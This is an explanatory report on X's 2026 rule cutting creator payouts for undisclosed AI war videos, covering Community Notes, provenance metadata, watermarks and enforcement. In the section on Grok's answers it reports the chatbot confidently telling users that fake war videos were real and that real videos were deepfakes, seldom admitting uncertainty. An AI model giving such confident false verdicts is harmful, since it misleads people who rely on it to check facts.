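A display rate of 22% is high for Community Notes. *A Deep Dive Into X's Community Notes*, from the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, analysed the whole public dataset of 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025. More than 90% of them never appeared under a post (Chopra, 2025, *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*). The two figures are not quite comparable, because Mantzarlis counted only notes that correctly identified AI fakes, while the institute counted all notes, including bad and pointless ones.

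It also counted notes that can never appear. In 2022, X stopped giving helpful status to notes that defend a post as accurate, according to *Fact-check?* (2026). These notes explain little of the failure rate. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, used data from September 2025 to March 2026. It found that X displayed 8.9% of all notes by human writers, and that 82.4% of all notes by human writers called the post misleading. Counting only the notes that called a post misleading raises the display rate to only about 11%.

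Raters also don't reject most of the notes that X never displays. In R Street Institute's data, only 4.1% of human notes became "not helpful", while 79.5% stayed in the queue. Some of those had too few ratings. Others, like Note A, had plenty, but X's software held them back because their support came from one side. Support from both sides is hard to get on the subject of war, and X displayed 7.1% of human notes about war and conflict.

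Brookings found the same weakness. The share of notes rated helpful has fallen, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) dates the start of the decline to May 2024. Brookings' explanation is that X can't send more volunteers to a crisis the way a company can reassign its own moderators.

A Brookings keyword search found 5,000 notes mentioning AI since the start of the war, which gives some idea of how many flags X might have received. If X displayed them at the rates that R Street Institute found for war notes, 7.1% for human writers and 13.2% for AI ones, about 350 to 660 would have appeared. This estimate is very rough because the search covered every subject, a note can mention AI without the post containing any AI material, and several notes may concern the same post. Still, it suggests that X displayed hundreds rather than thousands of notes about AI over those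 weeks.

### How long a note takes

In R Street Institute's data, notes that got a verdict typically got it after about six hours, and closer to five by early 2026. About a quarter took longer than 15 hours, and a tenth took longer than 45. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a similar median of 6.2 hours for helpful notes.

But that clock starts only when somebody writes the note. *The trust-consensus paradox*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a group that studies extremism and disinformation, measured from the misleading post itself and found a median lag of more than 15 hours before a helpful note appeared. For health misinformation, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours of voting, so more of the delay came from waiting for someone to write a note than from waiting for raters to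 agree.

By ISD's figure, a fake posted at noon would get its note after 3 a.m. the next day. ISD adds that most views come in the first hours, so the note doesn't reach most of the audience.

The delay matters less for a penalty on earnings. X pays every two weeks, so if it ends each pay period on a fixed day, a 15-hour delay would push the note past the cutoff for fewer than one post in twenty. For the rest, X would know about the note before it paid for the post. The 90-day suspension also costs the creator the same whether X imposes it after one hour or two days.

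Delay still helps the creator in other ways. They can post more fakes before X contacts them, and they can delete the post. Research that Miller and colleagues cite found that a displayed note raises the odds of deletion by 103%. Bier did not say whether a creator who deletes a video after a note appears would still be suspended.

Late notes are also less likely to appear at all. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* found that the longer contributors took to write a note, the smaller its chance of being rated helpful. Li and Bakker attribute this partly to a penalty in the scoring model, which pulls every note's term towards zero and takes a good number of ratings to overcome. A late note reaches fewer raters because most people have already scrolled past the post.

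For the same reason, a creator who posts thirty small fakes is probably safer from the penalty than one who posts a single popular fake. Each small post may never reach ten willing raters, even if the thirty together draw as many paid views. X has a partial remedy for copies. Human contributors can attach a note to an image or video itself, and the note then appears on every post with matching media, which X said sometimes means thousands of posts. X's Community Notes account announced that AI writers can now do this too. If the payment rule treats each match as a flag, one good note on the Tel Aviv clip could have flagged most of its 300 copies.

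### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own Community Notes team run AI systems that propose notes, though people still rate them. These systems wrote 13.9% of the displayed notes in the seven months to March 2026, according to R Street Institute, so humans wrote most of the notes that could have triggered the rule in its first weeks. *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, a public tracker that also counts notes drafted by AI and revised by people, shows the AI share peaking at almost 59% on 5 May. In June, a single AI writer, run by X's team and built on Grok, produced 52% of displayed notes.

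Miller and colleagues credit AI note writers with helping to raise the daily number of displayed Community Notes by 86% in about a year. In June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI, so many of those posts might otherwise have had none.

It is less clear how useful AI note writers are against AI war fakes. R Street Institute found that they marked posts as containing manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for human writers. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared 1,614 of its notes with human ones. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes overall, but the advantage was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suspect that AI writers do best where authoritative sources already exist.

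Before X's own AI note writer submits a note saying that a video is out of context, another model checks that the cited source contains exactly the same footage. This works for recycled footage such as the 2017 film from Ukraine, but for a generated video the writer needs a published fact-check or some other evidence. Human contributors also rely on professionals (21 of the 49 notes in Mantzarlis's sample cited a fact-checking site), so they can't easily write a note before those sources publish.

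AI also does not increase the number of raters. De and colleagues examined notes that people revise together with AI, a format X introduced in February 2026. They found that X displayed these notes less often than notes by humans or AI alone, largely because too few people took part. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* counted almost 1.3 million enrolled volunteers in October 2025, but found signs of fatigue among them.

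### When the footage is real

A mistaken note can do more harm under the March rule because it can cost its target three months' income, not just the earnings from one post.

The requirement for agreement protects well against a partisan attack, since one camp cannot easily push a note through alone, but much less well against a mistake that both camps make. For example, compressed phone video of a night-time explosion can look artificial to anybody. Brookings points out that volunteers may lack specialist AI-detection tools or trust them too much, and that open-source investigators have already used supposed AI detection to dismiss authentic images of this war as fake.

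Some of Grok's errors could also turn up in proposed Community Notes, because X's main AI note writer uses versions of the same model, though with a good deal of extra training and checking. Grok wrongly flagged videos of Netanyahu as deepfakes, which fed rumours about where he was. Chopra, Dubey and Pestre reported in *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* that it also told users that numerous AI visuals from the war were real. Human raters would have to catch any such errors in proposed notes.

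A person who filmed a real strike and finds an "AI-generated" note under the video has few ways to respond. Friends can propose a note confirming that the footage is authentic, but X will never display it. They can also rate the wrong note unhelpful, which helps only if enough people from the other side agree. The poster can request additional review of the note and appeal any suspension. These other options might work, but they are difficult for someone in a war zone with a poor connection.

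Organized groups can also remove an accurate note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra, which asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote against a note on one of its posts. The note had gained "helpful" status about three hours after its author proposed it, and lost that status about a day later. The Tow Center, the research group behind the article, found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another.

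X has added defences against manipulated ratings, including a comparison with scores from randomly chosen raters, but the March rule gives creators a stronger motive to manipulate them. Bier did not say whether a suspension stands if the note behind it disappears. If the suspension is lifted, a creator with a loyal following could try to get back into the payment programme by having followers vote the note down.

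### Which notes count

All of this assumes, as Mantzarlis did, that only a displayed note triggers the rule. If proposed notes count too, X would have learned of all 49 posts in his sample instead of 11.

X couldn't sensibly suspend people automatically over proposed notes. Any single contributor could then threaten a rival's income by proposing one, and even a note defending a video as genuine would count against it. It's also unclear what X would do with notes that it shows only to a test group, as it has with its experimental scoring method.

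A more workable version would treat every proposed note as a tip for X's staff to check. This would fit X's help page on Community Notes, where the company promises that a post with a note "will not be labeled, removed, or addressed by X" unless X finds a violation of its rules or terms. That implies someone at X has to make that finding separately.

The workload would be modest. R Street Institute's monthly figures suggest that contributors and AI systems together wrote roughly 62,000 to 78,000 notes in February 2026. If 7 or 8% of them mentioned AI, as Brookings found for that period, reviewers would have about 150 to 220 notes a day to check, and they could dismiss many in seconds because those notes would concern bots, photos or other subjects. A handful of people could start reviewing when a volunteer first proposes a note, instead of waiting hours for ten ratings.

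X would then have to decide for itself whether a video was real, often before the raters had agreed. Creators would lose the main protection that Community Notes offers them, and X would be doing the kind of fact-checking that Musk has spent years handing over to volunteers.

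## Metadata, watermarks and other technical signals

Bier also said X would identify an AI video "if the content contains meta data (or other signals) from generative AI tools", as quoted by 404 Media. This method needs no volunteers, and the signal can be in the file at upload, hours before anyone writes a note. But it works only if the AI tool adds the signal, the signal survives whatever people do to the file before it reaches X, and X can read it.

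### What metadata and watermarks record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains Content Credentials, the main standard for provenance metadata. A tool that supports the standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to each file it produces. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) sets out the minimum information for a newly generated file: the time of creation, the name of the tool and a code for the kind of source. One code means that an AI model made all of the content, and another means that someone used AI to enhance or alter existing material, such as a real photograph.

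The manifest also contains a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents, and is signed with a private cryptographic key. If anyone later changes the picture or the manifest, the two no longer match, and checking software can detect the mismatch. But anyone can delete the whole manifest, and the file then looks like any other video with no recorded history.

If someone trims an AI video in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that lists the trim as a human edit and refers to the original file. X's software would have to follow that reference to detect that the video was AI-generated.

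Bier left open whether the rule covers real footage altered with AI, and the source codes could help answer that. But a platform has to use such distinctions carefully. According to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026), when Meta put "Made with AI" labels on Instagram posts, photographers found them on real pictures that they had barely edited, in some cases only cropped in Photoshop. Under X's rule, the same mistake could cost somebody three months' income.

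A watermark is part of the picture. Google's SynthID adds one after an AI model has finished an image. One neural network makes changes to the pixels that are too small for people to see, and another later checks for the pattern. The watermark holds much less information than a manifest, but deleting data attached to the file doesn't remove it.

In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the system that Google offers to partners. They watermarked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common changes to them, including to their colour, quality and shape. The detector found 99.98% of the marks at a setting that wrongly flags one unmarked image in a thousand. With every change at its most severe, it found 99.72%, while the best rival system found 83.37%.

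Those are very good numbers, but they come from Google's own engineers and are for still images. They also measure how well the mark survives ordinary wear, not deliberate attempts to remove it. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security against such attempts is impossible. X would also get about 1,000 false alarms if it checked a million unmarked images at that setting.

### From the generator to X

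OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was among the popular tools in March 2026, but OpenAI has since discontinued it. At Sora's launch, OpenAI said every video had a visible watermark, an invisible one and C2PA metadata.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), however, reported that the version for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor the metadata, and that subscribers to the most expensive plan could download some videos without the visible mark. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, also disputed the claim about metadata, based on tests of downloaded videos. The Washington Post found metadata on its own clip, so the result may have depended on how the user obtained the file.

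Sora's videos were still better marked than those from much of the competition. Someone who plans to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no markings. In the European Union, AI companies had no legal duty to mark their systems' output until 2 August 2026, five months after X's rule, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

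A poster might trim a downloaded clip, add a caption or convert it to another format. OpenAI warns on its help page that everyday actions like converting a file or taking a screenshot can remove Content Credentials, and recording a video off the screen can presumably remove them too. An invisible watermark often survives light edits and cropping, but heavy compression can destroy it. Visible watermarks are also easy to remove, since online services have appeared that strip them from Sora videos.

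In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials and uploaded it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. The article doesn't list the platforms, but X was evidently one of them, since the newspaper asked it for comment. Twitter belonged to the C2PA coalition until Musk bought the company.

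X could read a video's metadata when the file is uploaded and then discard it, so removing the metadata doesn't prove that X ignores it. But anyone who downloads the video from X and reposts it uploads a file without metadata. If the fake video of missiles over Tel Aviv ever had metadata, most of its 300 copies had probably lost it. Volunteers writing a Community Note can't inspect the metadata of a video on X either.

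| Stage | C2PA metadata | Visible watermark | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Only if the tool supports it | Only on some tools | Only on some tools |
| Editing or conversion | Often lost | Easy to crop or erase | Usually survives light changes |
| Upload to X | X can read it, then removes it | Stays visible | X needs a matching detector |
| Download from X and new upload | Gone | Remains if nobody erased it | May survive |

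An invisible watermark is the signal most likely to remain in a copied video posted to X, but X can't find it without the right detector. OpenAI's checking tools look only for signals from OpenAI products, and in October 2025 its detector for Sora's invisible watermark was for internal use only. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found them for six and fooled all but one. X has not said whether it has access to any of these detectors.

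Grok's videos should be the easiest for X to recognize, because Musk's companies control both the generator and the platform. The watermarks that Social Media Today described on Grok's output help viewers who notice them, but Grok did not support C2PA when Roboin Blog tested it in March 2026. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories to the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content, updated on 18 November, includes Google, Meta and OpenAI but not X or xAI, which develops Grok.

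### Tests of platform labels

When X announced its rule, Silverman and Mantzarlis called metadata a sensible but imperfect signal and pointed to an audit that Indicator had published the previous October. Over three weeks, Indicator had posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app generator.

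Mantzarlis repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105. Labels were missing partly because of the generators. Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to its own AI output, although it helps run C2PA. The device Mantzarlis uploaded from also affected the results.

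Labelling works when the AI tool attaches metadata and the platform uses it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March audit, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), a summary by IPTC, the news industry's standards body. These audits may understate what platforms detect, because platforms sometimes read the metadata for internal purposes without showing users a label, as Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator. X needs only to read the metadata to stop a payment.

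Indicator did not include X in either audit. It chose platforms that had promised to label AI content.

The closest thing to a test of X's detection used only three AI images, which Roboin Blog uploaded after X began adding "Made with AI" labels automatically in March. X labelled the image from ChatGPT but not those from Google's Gemini or Grok. The Gemini result is odd, because Gemini's images contain C2PA metadata and other users reported that X had labelled their Gemini images.

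The internal name of X's alert includes "C2PA_AI_DETECTED", so X evidently reads the metadata in at least some cases. But three still images aren't enough to establish a detection rate.

If X also checks videos this way, it would automatically label those with readable metadata as soon as they were posted. That would leave little undisclosed AI for X to punish, mostly in videos that had lost their metadata or never had any.

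### The Tehran Times image

A watermark helped expose one of the best-known fakes of the war. BBC Verify ran the Tehran Times' satellite picture of a wrecked American base through Google's SynthID detector, which found that a Google AI tool had generated or edited it. The newspaper had already posted the picture on X, so the watermark had apparently survived an upload that would probably have removed metadata.

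The detector could not show how much of the picture AI had changed, or whether the damage was real. BBC Verify confirmed from several videos that on the first day of the war Iran struck the Bahrain base shown in the underlying photograph. But the parked cars in the picture matched an older satellite image, which showed that the picture was not evidence of that strike.

X's rule did not apply to the picture because it was a still image. Someone could have used the same methods on a video, but nothing suggests that X ran a SynthID check on this post or any other.

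### The "other signals"

X has not explained what Bier meant by "other signals". Invisible watermarks and the visible mark on Grok's videos would both fit, since they come from AI tools.

X may also use a classifier, which is software that estimates from the picture alone whether AI made it. According to Roboin Blog, X probably relied on something besides C2PA, partly because some users said they had received the automatic label on images made without AI. A commercial classifier from Hive rated all three of the blog's test images as AI with 99.9% confidence, which shows that such software can work well on unaltered files straight from the generator.

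War videos are rarely clean files. Gowal and colleagues describe classifiers as generally less reliable than watermarks, though they are promoting a watermark of their own. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the EU's marking code left the detection of unmarked AI content optional because its drafters thought the methods were not yet mature enough.

X might also look at how accounts behave. On 4 March Bier wrote that the 31 hacked accounts run by a man in Pakistan had all changed their usernames to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the strikes began. He added that X was "getting much faster at detecting this", according to *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026), a report in the Pakistani newspaper the Express Tribune. "This" could equally mean AI videos or networks of hacked accounts. X can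 detect 31 accounts taking similar names on one day without examining any videos. However, a name change isn't a signal from an AI tool, so by Bier's own wording it could help X decide which accounts to check but would not establish a violation.

Later in March, Social Media Today reported that X was testing an "AI content detected" alert that users would see before posting or reposting. Bier had also said that X was working to improve its detection. Neither statement included an error rate.

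### Grok's answers about war videos

Many people on X tried to check videos by asking Grok, which often gave them wrong answers. When users asked about the fake video of missiles striking Tel Aviv, Grok replied that it was real in many of the cases BBC Verify saw. Chopra and colleagues found the same problem with many other fakes.

In June 2025, during the previous round of fighting between Israel and Iran, an AI video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) collected 312 Grok replies about the video. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies described it as showing real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, and some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

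Grok's replies improved once it had a note to cite, although some still called the footage real. For another AI video, which showed collapsing buildings, Grok based its wrong answers on accurate news reports about Iranian strikes. It was checking whether such an attack was plausible, which is little evidence that a particular video is authentic.

In NewsGuard's tests, Grok told users in only 13% of cases that it could not detect AI-generated content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5%.

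There is no evidence that Grok decides who loses payments under the March rule. Its replies to users are neither Community Notes nor metadata, so they have no role in the process Bier described. If X counted them among its "other signals", it would need them most in the hours before a note appears, which is when the DFRLab results suggest they would be least reliable.

### Precision and recall

Mantzarlis, who also directs a trust and safety programme at Cornell Tech, told Chopra and colleagues that X was unlikely to guarantee "both high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged videos that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking videos that X flags.

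In an invented example, creators in the payment programme post 1,000 war videos, of which 100 are AI-generated and undisclosed. The other 900 are real footage, game recordings or properly disclosed AI videos. X can use a strict detector, which flags a video only when it finds a clear trace of an AI tool, or a loose one, which also flags anything that looks artificial.

| Invented figures | Strict detector | Loose detector |
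|---|---|---|
| Videos flagged | 40 | 180 |
| Undisclosed AI videos caught | 38 | 90 |
| Undisclosed AI videos missed | 62 | 10 |
| Other videos wrongly flagged | 2 | 90 |
| Precision | 38 ÷ 40 = 95% | 90 ÷ 180 = 50% |
| Recall | 38 ÷ 100 = 38% | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |

The strict detector wrongly flags two videos. One might be real footage sharpened with an AI tool, and the other might be an AI video with a Farsi disclosure that X's software failed to recognize. The 62 videos it misses would include copies downloaded from X, screen recordings and videos from tools that add no marks. A beginner who uploads a file straight from the generator is more likely to lose payments than someone who knows how to remove the marks.

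The loose detector misses only ten fakes, but half of the videos it flags don't break the rule. If X automatically suspended everyone flagged, it would wrongly punish 90 creators, who might include people who filmed real explosions at night on cheap phones.

The result also depends on how common the fakes are. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 videos are undisclosed AI and the loose detector has the same error rates. It catches 9 fakes and wrongly flags 99 other videos, so its precision falls from 50% to about 8%. A detector that seemed tolerable in the first week of the war could therefore do far more harm than good in a month with fewer fakes.

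X could have its staff check every flag before suspending anyone. That would spare some of the 90, but a reviewer looking at unmarked footage of an explosion may have no better evidence than the software. Bier's rule allows either a Community Note or a technical signal to flag a video. This catches more fakes than either method alone, but it also flags more real videos by mistake. If X required both, it would wrongly suspend very few people, but a poster could avoid suspension by recording the video off a screen.

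## What X enforced, and the end of the payment programme

X hasn't said whom it suspended under the March rule or how many creators lost payments, so nobody outside the company can work out the precision or recall of its detection. It described one case from the rule's first night, and it has said much more about penalties under other rules.

### The 31 hacked accounts

Bier wrote on 4 March that X had the previous night found the 31 hacked "Iran War Monitor" accounts, which were posting AI war videos, and the man in Pakistan who ran them. He added that X was "eliminating the incentive to do this", as quoted in Bulut's (2026) opinion piece for the news site JNS, *X exposes Pakistan-based operator spreading AI-generated Iranian war propaganda*.

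Neither Bulut nor the Express Tribune, which embedded the post, quotes Bier as saying that X suspended the accounts, returned them to their owners or withheld any money. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake War Videos Spread via Hacked Accounts on X* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that X "has taken action against these accounts". But an AI system wrote that summary, which doesn't specify the action.

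X probably shut the accounts down or gave them back, since it would be strange to announce the find and leave the man in control. Outsiders can't confirm this, because Bier gave no usernames. He also didn't say how many people had watched the videos or whether any of the accounts were in the payment programme.

Even if X closed all 31 accounts, it may not have done so under the March rule. X has reason to act against a hacked account whatever it posts, and suspending payments for 90 days would mainly punish the owner who had lost control of it. The rule also covered only videos posted after the announcement on 3 March. X found the accounts that same night, so many of their videos were probably posted too early for the rule to cover.

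Bulut presents the rule as X's response to these accounts, but the dates make that doubtful. X announced the rule on 3 March, and "last night" in a post of 4 March means the night of 3 March. Earlier cases of the same kind may well have prompted the rule.

### Grant Cardone and the Burj Khalifa

Reporters documented Grant Cardone's case better. He ignored Bier's invitation to label his AI video of the Burj Khalifa burning. By 6 March, he had neither deleted the post nor apologized for it, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis.

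The following week, Chopra and colleagues described a premium account that had posted an AI video of the tower in flames and ignored a request from Bier to label it. The post was still online and had more than two million views. They didn't name the account, but it was almost certainly Cardone's.

The video's subject alone would not establish that, because other accounts posted similar clips. Tereszcuk (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Burj Khalifa On Fire Amid US Attack On Iran*, a fact-check for Lead Stories, examined one that @MojtabaSpoof posted on 2 March, boasting that all 1,800 missiles fired at the tower had hit it. Bier's request is a better clue, because he is unlikely to have asked two premium accounts to label videos of the same burning building and been ignored by both.

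Neither report mentions a penalty, and no public sign of one has appeared since. Cardone may not have broken the March rule. His post already had a helpful Community Note in the data X had published by the night of 2 March, so he shared the video before the rule existed. X could still have considered the post under its older ban on misleading media, but the post stayed up.

Under Musk's 2023 rule, the helpful note should have cost Cardone the earnings from that post, but the amount was tiny. If a tenth of the two million views came from verified users, the payout would be about 2 dollars at Graham's estimated rate and 200 dollars at the highest rate Light reported to Fortune. A suspension would also have stopped payments for Cardone's other posts, whose earnings aren't public. Still, it's hard to believe that a businessman left the video up for the money.

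Silverman and Mantzarlis suggested that X may have introduced the rule because of Cardone's refusal. If so, the rule came too late to cover his post, and its penalty was a loss of income he may not have cared about.

### The missing total

In mid-March AFP asked X for the number of creators who had lost payments under the rule, and got no answer. X doesn't appear to have published a figure in the months since. There is also no public report of a named creator losing payments under the rule, or of an appeal against such a suspension.

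X may still have suspended some creators. A suspended account can keep its blue check and go on posting, so other users see no difference. The creators would know, but they have little reason to announce that X caught them passing off fake missile strikes as real.

Creators do complain about their payments, though. In March, X proposed to remove the financial incentive for them to post about politics outside their own countries. According to Social Media Today, Musk dropped the plan after some of his favourite users objected. If X had suspended many prominent accounts over war videos, at least a few would probably have protested too. So X more likely suspended few people, or mostly suspended small accounts that nobody was watching.

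The abandoned plan might have done more against fake war videos than the rule X kept. It would have removed the financial incentive for people in other countries to post about the Iran war, whether their videos came from an AI tool, a video game or an old war. X would have had to establish only where the account was based and what the post was about.

### Penalties under other rules

X has been more open about some of its other enforcement. The table compares the war-video rule with actions from 2026 that a reader might mistake for it.

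| When | What X did | Grounds | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around February | Removed blue checks from accounts of Iranian officials and state media | A report had raised possible breaches of US sanctions | Some of more than two dozen accounts |
| From 3 March | Threatened to suspend payments for 90 days, then permanently | Undisclosed AI war videos | No figure |
| July | Removed accounts from Creator Revenue Sharing | Engagement bait and copied posts | Nearly 4,000 accounts |
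| July | Removed chatbot accounts from the site | Automated AI replies | 42,000 accounts |

The first action followed a report by the Tech Transparency Project, which said X appeared to be profiting from the Iranian accounts' subscriptions. Losing a paid subscription also makes an account ineligible for payouts, but X took this action before the March rule and for reasons unrelated to AI. X also removed accounts in two pro-Iran networks, which is a different penalty from stopping payments.

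The July removals from the payment programme are the easiest to confuse with the war-video rule, because the penalty was similar. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported Bier's announcement that X would remove anyone from the programme who solicited engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied, and would refer the account to its policy team for suspension. Bier also said in the announcement that Grok had become better at catching such posts and that X had improved its detection of copied posts.

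X could enforce these rules without deciding whether a video was real. It can tell from a post itself that the post begs for replies, and it can identify a copied video by comparing it with an earlier upload. Bier said X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts "this cycle", presumably meaning the two-week pay period. The war-video rule depends on evidence that is slower to gather and less certain, so X would probably have caught far fewer people under that rule even with equal effort.

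X had also been slow to act on copying. PetaPixel's *X is Cracking Down on Accounts That Rip Off the Work of Photographers and Other Creators* (2026) reports that the astrophotographer Paul M. Smith found several accounts using his video of a meteor shower. He couldn't get X to do anything, so he sent copyright notices and had most of the accounts removed. Somebody who has made a fake video of a missile strike is less likely to draw attention to himself by sending such notices.

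X's measures against copying may have helped some makers of fakes. Bier said that if someone reuploaded a video with a watermark, an introduction or other edits, X would now "send monetized impressions to the original uploader". This is plainly fairer to photographers whose work is stolen, but it could also have let the first uploader of a fake war video collect the earnings from hundreds of copies, unless a note or a technical signal had led X to exclude it.

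Bier announced the removal of the 42,000 chatbot accounts as a way to protect human conversation on X, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). X is evidently willing to publish enforcement figures when they are large. That makes its silence about the war-video rule look a little worse, though a company might also keep quiet about a small but genuine number.

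### From Creator Revenue Sharing to Original Content Rewards

X stopped accepting new members into Creator Revenue Sharing on 7 August 2026. Its head of creators, Allegra Jacchia, said the incentives had become "misaligned" because some creators were reusing other people's material to earn payouts, according to Pavithran's Gulf News article *Elon Musk's X ends creator payouts*. Existing members kept earning until 7 September, and X scheduled the last payment for around 11 September.

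From 8 September, X began letting those members apply to the replacement, Original Content Rewards. It did not transfer anybody automatically.

Applicants almost certainly need 500,000 views by verified users in the Home timeline over the previous 90 days, not counting views of replies. X's help page gives this requirement, and Dragomir's *X Details Eligibility Rules for New Original Content Rewards Program* reports the same figure. Pavithran gives 5 million organic impressions in three months, but 5 million was the requirement for the old programme. That programme's help page was still online, and Pavithran's list repeats other wording from it.

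The new threshold is a tenth of the old one, but it counts only views from verified users in the Home timeline. The two are equally hard to reach if such views make up a tenth of an account's total, and the new one is harder if they make up less. Social Media Today puts the share of X users who subscribe to Premium at less than 1%, although subscribers probably use the site more than others do.

Under the old terms, a fake video with 10 million views would have given its poster twice the views needed to enter the programme. The new terms require 500,000 qualifying views. If a tenth of the video's views qualify, it still provides twice the number needed. If only one in a hundred qualifies, it provides 100,000.

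X kept the requirement of 500 verified followers and a paid subscription. Applicants must also be at least 18 and regularly post original content, and X excludes accounts that belong to political or government organizations. It doesn't have to admit everyone who qualifies.

Payouts now depend on "qualified impressions". X counts each Premium subscriber once per post, and only if at least half of the post was visible in the Home timeline. Repeat views of a fake by the same subscriber therefore don't add to its poster's total.

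### The rule under the new terms

X kept the war-video rule after the change. Its page for Original Content Rewards repeats the text from the old help page, including the penalties, and changes only the programme's name.

The page also keeps the effective date of 3 March 2026, six months before the new programme opened. The date may be left over from copying the text, or it may mean that violations under the old programme still count. If so, one more violation would permanently end payments to a creator whom X suspended in the spring. X doesn't say which is the case.

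Other terms in the new programme cover much of what Bier left out in March. X will not pay for a post that contains "disinformation or misleading content", has a helpful Community Note, or consists of someone else's content, downloaded and uploaded again. As written, these terms rule out payment for the 2017 footage from Ukraine and for AI photos of captured soldiers. They also exclude correctly labelled AI videos with captions that present them as current news, which the March rule allowed.

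X's basic penalty for these posts is to pay nothing for them, but it can also remove an account, temporarily or permanently, for failing to post "original and authentic content". The war-video rule has a fixed penalty, whereas a creator who posts recycled footage can't know in advance whether X will withhold a few dollars or end the account's payments.

The ban on paying for misleading content may also add less than it seems to. Social Media Today points out that X increasingly relies on Community Notes to decide what is correct. If X waits for a helpful note before it treats a post as misleading, it will miss the same posts as before.

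X also refuses to pay for anything "created or posted using automated means". Social Media Today thought this could include AI-generated images and videos, but noted that X had not mentioned them. The same page describes original work as something a creator has personally "written, filmed, designed, or produced". A person who types a prompt and chooses among the results might reasonably claim to have produced a video. If X rejects that claim, labelling an AI war video would protect its creator from suspension, but the video could no longer earn anything.

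### Suspensions that were already running

An account whose payments X had paused for an earlier violation could not join the new programme "at this time". A first violation of the war-video rule brought a 90-day suspension, so its effect on eligibility depended on when it was imposed. A creator suspended on 3 March could have earned again from 1 June and applied when applications opened on 8 September. Anyone suspended after about 10 June would still have been excluded when applications opened.

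X presumably lets such creators apply once the suspension ends, since it says "at this time" and separately bars accounts with a history of repeated violations. One suspension doesn't naturally count as such a history. A permanently suspended creator has no obvious way to become eligible again.

The timing of the audience requirement helps creators who have served a 90-day suspension. They can keep posting while suspended, and X counts views from the previous 90 days when they apply. A creator suspended on 1 September could therefore apply on 30 November with an audience built entirely during the suspension. X doesn't say on its page that it excludes views of misleading posts from this count, although those posts would earn nothing after the creator joined.

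X can also exclude people through the application process. It promises a decision within three business days and allows one appeal. If the appeal fails, the creator must wait 90 days to apply again, the same length as a first suspension under the war-video rule. X could refuse someone with a record of posting war fakes without finding a violation, and the refusal wouldn't appear in a count of suspensions even if X published one.

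On 1 November, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X launches new bonus program for video creators* that X had begun offering cash to invited users for posting videos. Under the help page's wording, a first violation of the war-video rule suspends a creator only from Original Content Rewards, which would not affect the bonus. A second violation stops "further payments", which is broader than Bier's original "suspension from the program" and could include the bonus. X chooses whom to invite, so it can leave out people who post fakes, but it can also invite someone serving a 90-day suspension.

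## What kept circulating after the rule

In mid-March, AI-generated war videos were still easy to find on X. Chopra and colleagues described several in their AFP report, including a tearful American soldier in a bombed-out embassy, captured US troops kneeling beside Iranian flags, and a destroyed American fleet. AFP fact-checkers in countries from Brazil to India had found many of the fakes on premium accounts. The Straits Times and other newspapers carried the report, and Daily Sabah's version, *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy* (2026), came out on 15 March, twelve days after Bier announced the rule.

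Joe Bodnar of ISD told AFP that AI content about the war was still flooding the feeds he monitored and that creators did not seem dissuaded. He pointed to a blue-check account's AI clip of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike on Israel, which had drawn more views than Bier's announcement. That comparison is limited evidence against the rule, because a video of a fake nuclear strike would probably draw more views than a notice about creator payments even if the rule were working well.

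AFP also didn't say when each video was posted, and the rule covers only videos posted after it was announced. One of AFP's examples, the burning Burj Khalifa, was almost certainly Grant Cardone's post from before the rule. Some of the other videos may also predate it.

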